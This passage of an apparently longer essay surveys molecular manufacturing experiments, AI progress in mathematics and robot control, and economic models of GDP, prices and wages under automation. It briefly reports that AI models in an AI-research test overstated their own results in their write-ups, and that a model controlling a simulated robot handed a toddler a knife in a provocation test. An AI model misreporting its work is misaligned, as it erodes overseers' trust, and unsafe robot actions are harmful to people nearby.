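| 10 cents | $2.15 |
| 1 cent | $0.49 |
| 0.1 cents | $0.32 |
| Free | $0.30 |

The first tenfold cut saves more than three quarters of the cost. After the second, even free electricity saves only another two cents.

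Freitas doubts that companies would let customers make more of these machines, since each buyer could then supply everyone else. The manufacturer could still use them to make copies for about $10 each, but it could decide how fast the technology spread.

#### Doubts and new experiments

A 2015 review by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is possible. The US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations in an earlier report, but did not consider them a reliable guide to the speed, error rate or efficiency of real systems. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible.

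The people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was plausible, but they disagreed about which materials it could handle and how to develop it. Drexler and another advocate, Chris Phoenix, thought a version that could transform society might arrive within a decade if there were heavy investment and agreement on a method. That decade has passed without such a version, but also without the investment and agreement, so it was not a fair test of their forecast.

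The best-known critic, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued that any tool for handling atoms would be too bulky and sticky to control a reaction precisely. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on recent experiments, points out that Drexler never denied the need for many specialised tools, automation and error correction. He and Smalley disagreed on the more basic question of whether such precise control was possible.

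New experiments weaken Smalley's objection. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a method that uses tall molecules standing on a surface as tools. Researchers move a flat silicon chip towards one of these molecules, which adds atoms to the chip or removes them.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent) and arranged 18 atoms in an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four atoms. Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another longtime advocate of the technology, are coauthors.

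One team worked at −269°C on silicon coated with hydrogen, leaving gaps where the carbon should go. Bare silicon was harder to control. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers' first tool gave the intended result on bare silicon only 40 to 60 percent of the time, which limited them to about five steps in a row. A tool redesigned to remove silicon atoms succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts at −196°C.

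Even a 93 percent success rate is far too low for a factory. At that rate, nine placements in a row would all succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row about once in a thousand tries. Error correction could help, and Blue and colleagues did a simple form of it by removing a stray atom.

The number of atoms is a bigger problem. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ of them. Placing them in pairs within 10,000 seconds would take about 2.5 million billion devices, each making a million placements a second, as in Drexler's design. Nobody could build that many one at a time, so the devices would have to help make each other. These experiments are good evidence for Hanson's first step but provide little evidence about the other four.

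Molecular manufacturing scores only 1 for research because somebody would have to design the machinery and everything it made. AI could do much of that design work, and Hall suggests that better machinery could in turn provide faster computers, sensors and robot parts for AI. The two candidates might work best together. But no working form of molecular manufacturing exists yet, so it is a possible follow-on to AI rather than a substitute for it.

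### How general AI is at the end of 2026

AI's strongest results are in mathematics. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of bread and cakes when flour and oven time are scarce. Airlines and refineries use it all the time. Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that an AI-generated algorithm released by OpenAI in November 2026 solves one of the field's two big open problems. The algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning its number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however many digits the problem's numbers have.

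Such an algorithm could still be slow in practice. If its running time grew as the sixth power of the problem's size, a problem of size 10,000 would take about 32,000 years on a computer that did a trillion steps a second. Existing software already solves most practical problems of this kind well. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published the first polynomial-time method for linear programming, an important result but too slow to replace older software. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method led to commercial software within a few years. Programmers don't need a laboratory or a factory to test whether a new algorithm is faster than existing software, so any practical uses could follow quickly.

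OpenAI's other result, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, has less obvious uses. Some common algorithms search for the best plan by moving between the corners of a many-sided shape. The conjecture held that there is always a short route between corners, and the disproof shows that sometimes there isn't one. The result will probably lead mainly to more mathematics.

Open-ended research has been harder for AI. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which two models tried to match a recent human method for training AI without having seen it. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated both results. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

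One test is not enough to measure research ability in general. Still, a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas a researcher looking for a better training method has to choose which expensive experiments to run and interpret the results. Developing a new material or drug is more like looking for a better training method.

General-purpose AI is improving quickly at physical work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), humanoid robots running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany and put them into containers in the right order. They succeeded 96 percent of the time, but the company did not report how many trials there were or how long each took.

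If the 96 percent applies to each bracket, a robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake 44 percent of the time. If it noticed every failure and retried that bracket once, that would rise to 97 percent. Noticing mistakes may therefore matter more than a slightly better grip.

The same model is much less reliable at some other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93 percent for closing a toolbox, 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model never succeeded at closing the toolbox or sweeping up the rubbish.

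Language models not built specifically for robots can now control them too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model used a simulated humanoid to practise each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, keeping only its own notes and code from practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

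Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for the purpose. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three months. These results are some of the best evidence that general ability carries over to physical work, although Playground says robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

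Safe behavior in text does not carry over completely to controlling a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models everyday situations both as text and through a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved safely in text but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. One brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so failure rates in ordinary use would be lower.

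By the three conditions, present AI is closer to AI limited to thinking than to AI with capable robots. It supplies a good deal of research effort and helps improve its own software, but it does very little physical production. That gap could close soon. Playground projects that if progress continued at its pace since September, the best system would complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year, with each task taking minutes and costing about $12.

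Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and forecasts about robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Price could be an obstacle even if Playground is right. A five-minute task costs $2.50 when done by a worker paid $30 an hour.

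## What fast or staggered arrival does to output, prices and wages

If robots do become cheaper than that worker, the effect on the economy will depend on which other technologies arrive with them. Follow-on technologies might arrive together, making robots, power, materials and medicines all plentiful within a few years. Or their arrival might be staggered, with software and factory goods becoming nearly free while separate bottlenecks hold back housing, electricity or new drugs for decades.

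### How GDP can miss abundance

Real GDP is the usual measure of an economy's output, adjusted for inflation. To calculate its growth, statisticians weight the growth in each good's output by the good's share of spending. If bread accounts for 20 percent of spending, 1 percent more bread adds 0.2 percent to real GDP. When a good becomes so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on it, each further 1 percent increase in its output adds less to real GDP.

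*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Philip Trammell, 2025) shows how extreme this can be in an economy with only two goods. Suppose the goods are food and concerts, and people spend $1 on food for every $66 on concerts. Each year, machines double the supply of food, its price halves, and people still spend $1 on it.

| After ten years | Only food doubles every year | Food and concerts both double every year |
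|---|---|---|
| Food | 1,024 times | 1,024 times |
| Concerts | No change | 1,024 times |
| Yearly growth in real GDP | 1.5% | 100% |
| Real GDP | 1.16 times | 1,024 times |

Food accounts for $1 of every $67 spent, so the 1.5 percent is one sixty-seventh of 100 percent. American statisticians average the spending shares at the start and end of each period, which would lower the figure to about 1.1 percent.

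In Trammell's story, this economy once produced only food, and GDP grew by 2 percent a year. Full automation then made concerts possible, and GDP grew by 30 percent a year for 14 years before progress in concerts stopped. Growth therefore ended up below its original 2 percent, even though machines make everything. If nobody had invented concerts, GDP would now be growing by 100 percent a year, but people would be worse off.

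This resembles cost disease, but Trammell argues that automating every existing task would cure ordinary cost disease, whereas new goods can keep creating new bottlenecks. Jess Riedel, replying to the post, thinks it is still basically cost disease. He argues that the result comes from assuming people soon have enough food, and that past productivity gains should already have revealed such limits. He expects rapid GDP growth as long as some people have unlimited wants, such as exploring other galaxies.

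The order in which technologies arrive can also change measured GDP (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*). Suppose housing takes half of all spending, but would take four fifths if food were nearly free. Doubling the housing stock before food gets cheap raises real GDP by 41 percent. Doubling it afterwards raises real GDP by 74 percent, although people end up with the same food and housing either way. Most growth models rule this out by assuming that everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they are.

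GDP is still a good guide to which countries are richer today, or whether this year is better than last, but it is a much worse guide to which of two possible futures would be better. Trammell gives even odds that real GDP growth will peak at no more than ten times its present rate, partly because he sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will hold it back permanently. But he is not confident that growth will be slow. If machines do automate everything, his middle 50% range for peak growth runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate.

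Valuing everything at today's prices would not solve the problem. Trammell imagines that someone finds a way to make caviar very cheaply and builds a car that runs on it. GDP at this year's prices might rise enormously, though daily life would have changed little. Binder avoids prices by measuring physical output, which he considers a better guide to military power and material abundance. During a take-off, it makes sense to track several physical quantities, such as electricity, steel and robots, alongside GDP.

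### What gets cheaper and what gets dearer

Staggered arrival makes prices diverge. The table shows this for the earlier example of an economy that makes factory goods and care, where the elasticity of substitution was 0.5 and the amount of care stayed fixed. Prices are adjusted for general inflation, and each starts at 100.

| Supply of factory goods | Price of goods | Price of care | Care's share of income |
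|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 44 | 178 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 316 | 89% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 400 | 100% |

If care also became eight times as plentiful, relative prices would stay the same and people could buy eight times as much of both.

Who earns the extra income depends on why care is scarce. If there are too few carers, their pay rises. If there are plenty of carers but the city licenses only ten care homes, most of the gain goes to the owners of the homes. Two economies whose statistics show the same bottleneck could therefore have very different levels of inequality.

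Some things might stay scarce even if all the technologies arrived together. Trammell lists natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government, and the human touch. He points out that banning people from renting out beaches and artefacts or selling their labour could make real GDP grow faster, even though people would lose things they valued, because those slow-growing items would drop out of the calculation.

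Even goods that eventually become abundant may get more expensive first, as Binder expects physical goods to do early in a build-out. Suppose factories make 1,000 machine tools a year, and ordinary buyers spend $100 million on them, or $100,000 each. Robot makers then start buying 600 a year. If ordinary buyers still spend $100 million, the remaining 400 cost them $250,000 each. A few years later, the factories make 4,000 a year and robot makers buy 2,000. If ordinary buyers still spend $100 million, they pay $50,000 each for the other 2,000.

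With joint arrival, such a shortage ends once the industries that supply machine tools have expanded. With staggered arrival, it can last much longer, because new machine-tool factories are little use without electricity to run them. A rise in the price of machinery could therefore be an early sign of a take-off or a sign that a bottleneck is stopping one. It would take a year or two of production figures to tell which.

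### Why wages could rise or fall

Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it. If output rises 50-fold while labour's share falls from 60 to 3 percent, total wages rise 2.5-fold. If the share falls to 1 percent, total wages fall by a sixth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the theory and find that automating production would very probably raise growth and push labour's share towards zero. They find no agreement about what would happen to wages, which depend on three things.

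The simplest factor is returns to scale, meaning how much output rises when an economy has more of every input. If doubling workers and equipment doubles output, robots affect wages much as immigrants do. Robots with the same mix of skills as people leave wages unchanged once investors have supplied enough equipment for both people and robots. If robots are better at some jobs and worse at others, people's total wages rise, though those who compete most directly with robots may lose.

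Natural resources make this less favourable because more robots have to share the same land. Suppose land earns 5 percent of income and technology improves only the machines. In the version of the model that Trammell and Korinek examine, wages then rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. That threshold is very high, so even a modest human advantage would be enough for wages to rise. But if robots could do every job equally well, wages would fall towards zero.

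The third is the direction of technical change. Investors can put money into robots or into equipment that people use. If robots become more efficient, investors move money to them and people have less equipment to work with. Suppose equipment earns a third of the income in ordinary workplaces and robots become 10 percent more efficient every year. The technology that people use has to improve by more than 5 percent a year, or wages will fall.

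Trammell and Korinek describe work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise while machines take over more tasks, then fall once machines can do the last of them. The initial rise is fairly certain, because each newly automated task lets people concentrate on those that remain. The later fall depends on details that current data cannot settle. Rising wages during a take-off would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

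Demand for human work could also survive full automation. People still spend a good deal on horses and sailboats, though engines have replaced them for most practical purposes. Korinek suggests that people may keep paying for human childcare, sport, art and religious services.

### Bottleneck work and other work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) gives a more definite answer by assuming that AI can do all valuable work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if its price would rise without limit if the economy kept growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, science and logistics. Supplementary work is everything else, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and academic economics.

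Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work in his model, though people may still do some of it. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, because automating it would use computing power that is more valuable elsewhere.

Wages then depend on the cost of the computing needed to replace a person. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes $15 of computing, no employer will pay more than $15 for that hour, but the accountant can still earn that much because the work frees $15 of computing for other uses. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise employers would automate those jobs too. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

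Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. As a rough estimate, if that pace continued, it would match eight billion people in about eight years, and labour's share in Restrepo's model could then be no more than half. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are a thousand times higher, which would add another eight years.

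Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be higher than before AI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. They would leave if they could earn more there, so competition keeps total wages at least at their old level.

Restrepo admits that this fails if workers also need other scarce resources. A group that wanted to farm without AI would have to compete for land and energy with companies that can pay far more. Trammell and Korinek find the same problem with natural resources. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, but that assumes away some of the bottlenecks that matter most with staggered arrival. His result also concerns wages as a whole, so many individuals could still lose.

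#### Smooth and sudden changes in pay

In Restrepo's model, pay changes gradually and total wages rise throughout if people already know how to automate the work but have too little computing power to do it all. If computing power is plentiful but each task can be automated only after its own breakthrough, pay moves in jumps.

Suppose robots learn to do everything on a building site except the wiring. Builders compete for electricians, whose pay rises from $40 an hour to $120. Robots then learn to do wiring for $30 an hour, and electricians' pay drops to $30 almost immediately. Staggered arrival can therefore be harder on individual workers than joint arrival, even if the whole economy changes more slowly. It could also encourage people to spend years training for a job just before its pay collapses.

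#### If physical work stays human

Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking or handling objects is often harder for machines than doing mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions by supposing that some essential physical tasks can never be automated. In that case, people keep a positive share of income for as long as they do those tasks.

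In Bara's numerical example, thinking and physical work are equally important, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of thinking. Labour starts with all the income. Its share falls to half after 11.5 years, when machines take over thinking, and to zero after about 92 years, when they can do physical work too.

Those dates depend on computing power growing by only 22 percent a year. If it doubled every ten months, as the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips has, machines could do the physical work after about 22 years. The steady half share also depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1. With the lower elasticities that the weak-links view requires, workers in physical jobs would take a growing share of income while they remained the bottleneck, as carers do in the table above. Bara's permanent version assumes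 that machines can never do some tasks, and recent progress in robot control makes that harder to believe.

### What had shown up by late 2026

American productivity growth has picked up slightly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures vary widely, and the first estimate was 3.6 percent.

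| United States, businesses outside farming | Change |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, year to third quarter of 2026 | +2.4% |
| Total output, same period | +2.6% |
| Hourly pay after inflation, same period | +0.7% |
| Output per hour, yearly average since late 2019 | +2.3% |
| Output per hour, yearly average 2007–2019 | +1.5% |
| Output per hour, yearly average since 1947 | +2.2% |

The recent average is well above the 2010s average but almost the same as the average since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year, so there is no sign yet that robots are transforming factories.

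Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Theories of automation predict such a fall, but the share had been declining since about 2000, long before modern AI could have had much effect.

AI companies have grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

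Forecasters also underestimated AI's abilities. Todd predicted that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, in 2030, and it had already reached 94 percent by September 2026. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Even $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3 percent of American output, and some of it comes from abroad.

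Mathematics and software are progressing rapidly, while factory productivity is flat and overall growth is ordinary. This pattern fits staggered arrival better than joint arrival, but the evidence is weak because the pattern would look much the same if a joint arrival had not started yet. Trammell and Korinek note that if automated research sets off the take-off, economic statistics should show little sign of it beforehand. Measured productivity could also be too low because statistics miss some of the investment that new technologies require, an effect known as the productivity J-curve.

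Suppose someone thinks at first that the technologies are equally likely to arrive at staggered times or together in the 2030s. Suppose they also think figures like these have a 95 percent chance of appearing if arrival will be staggered, and an 80 percent chance if the technologies will arrive together. Seeing the figures should raise their confidence in staggered arrival only from 50 to 54 percent.

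Production of robots and the machines that make them would be more informative than real GDP growth. Trammell and Korinek report that, as of 2025, the supply chains for robots and computer equipment showed little evidence of an approaching growth explosion. If output in those supply chains began doubling every year while prices fell, the follow-on technologies would be much more likely to arrive together, even if real GDP was still growing by 2 or 3 percent.
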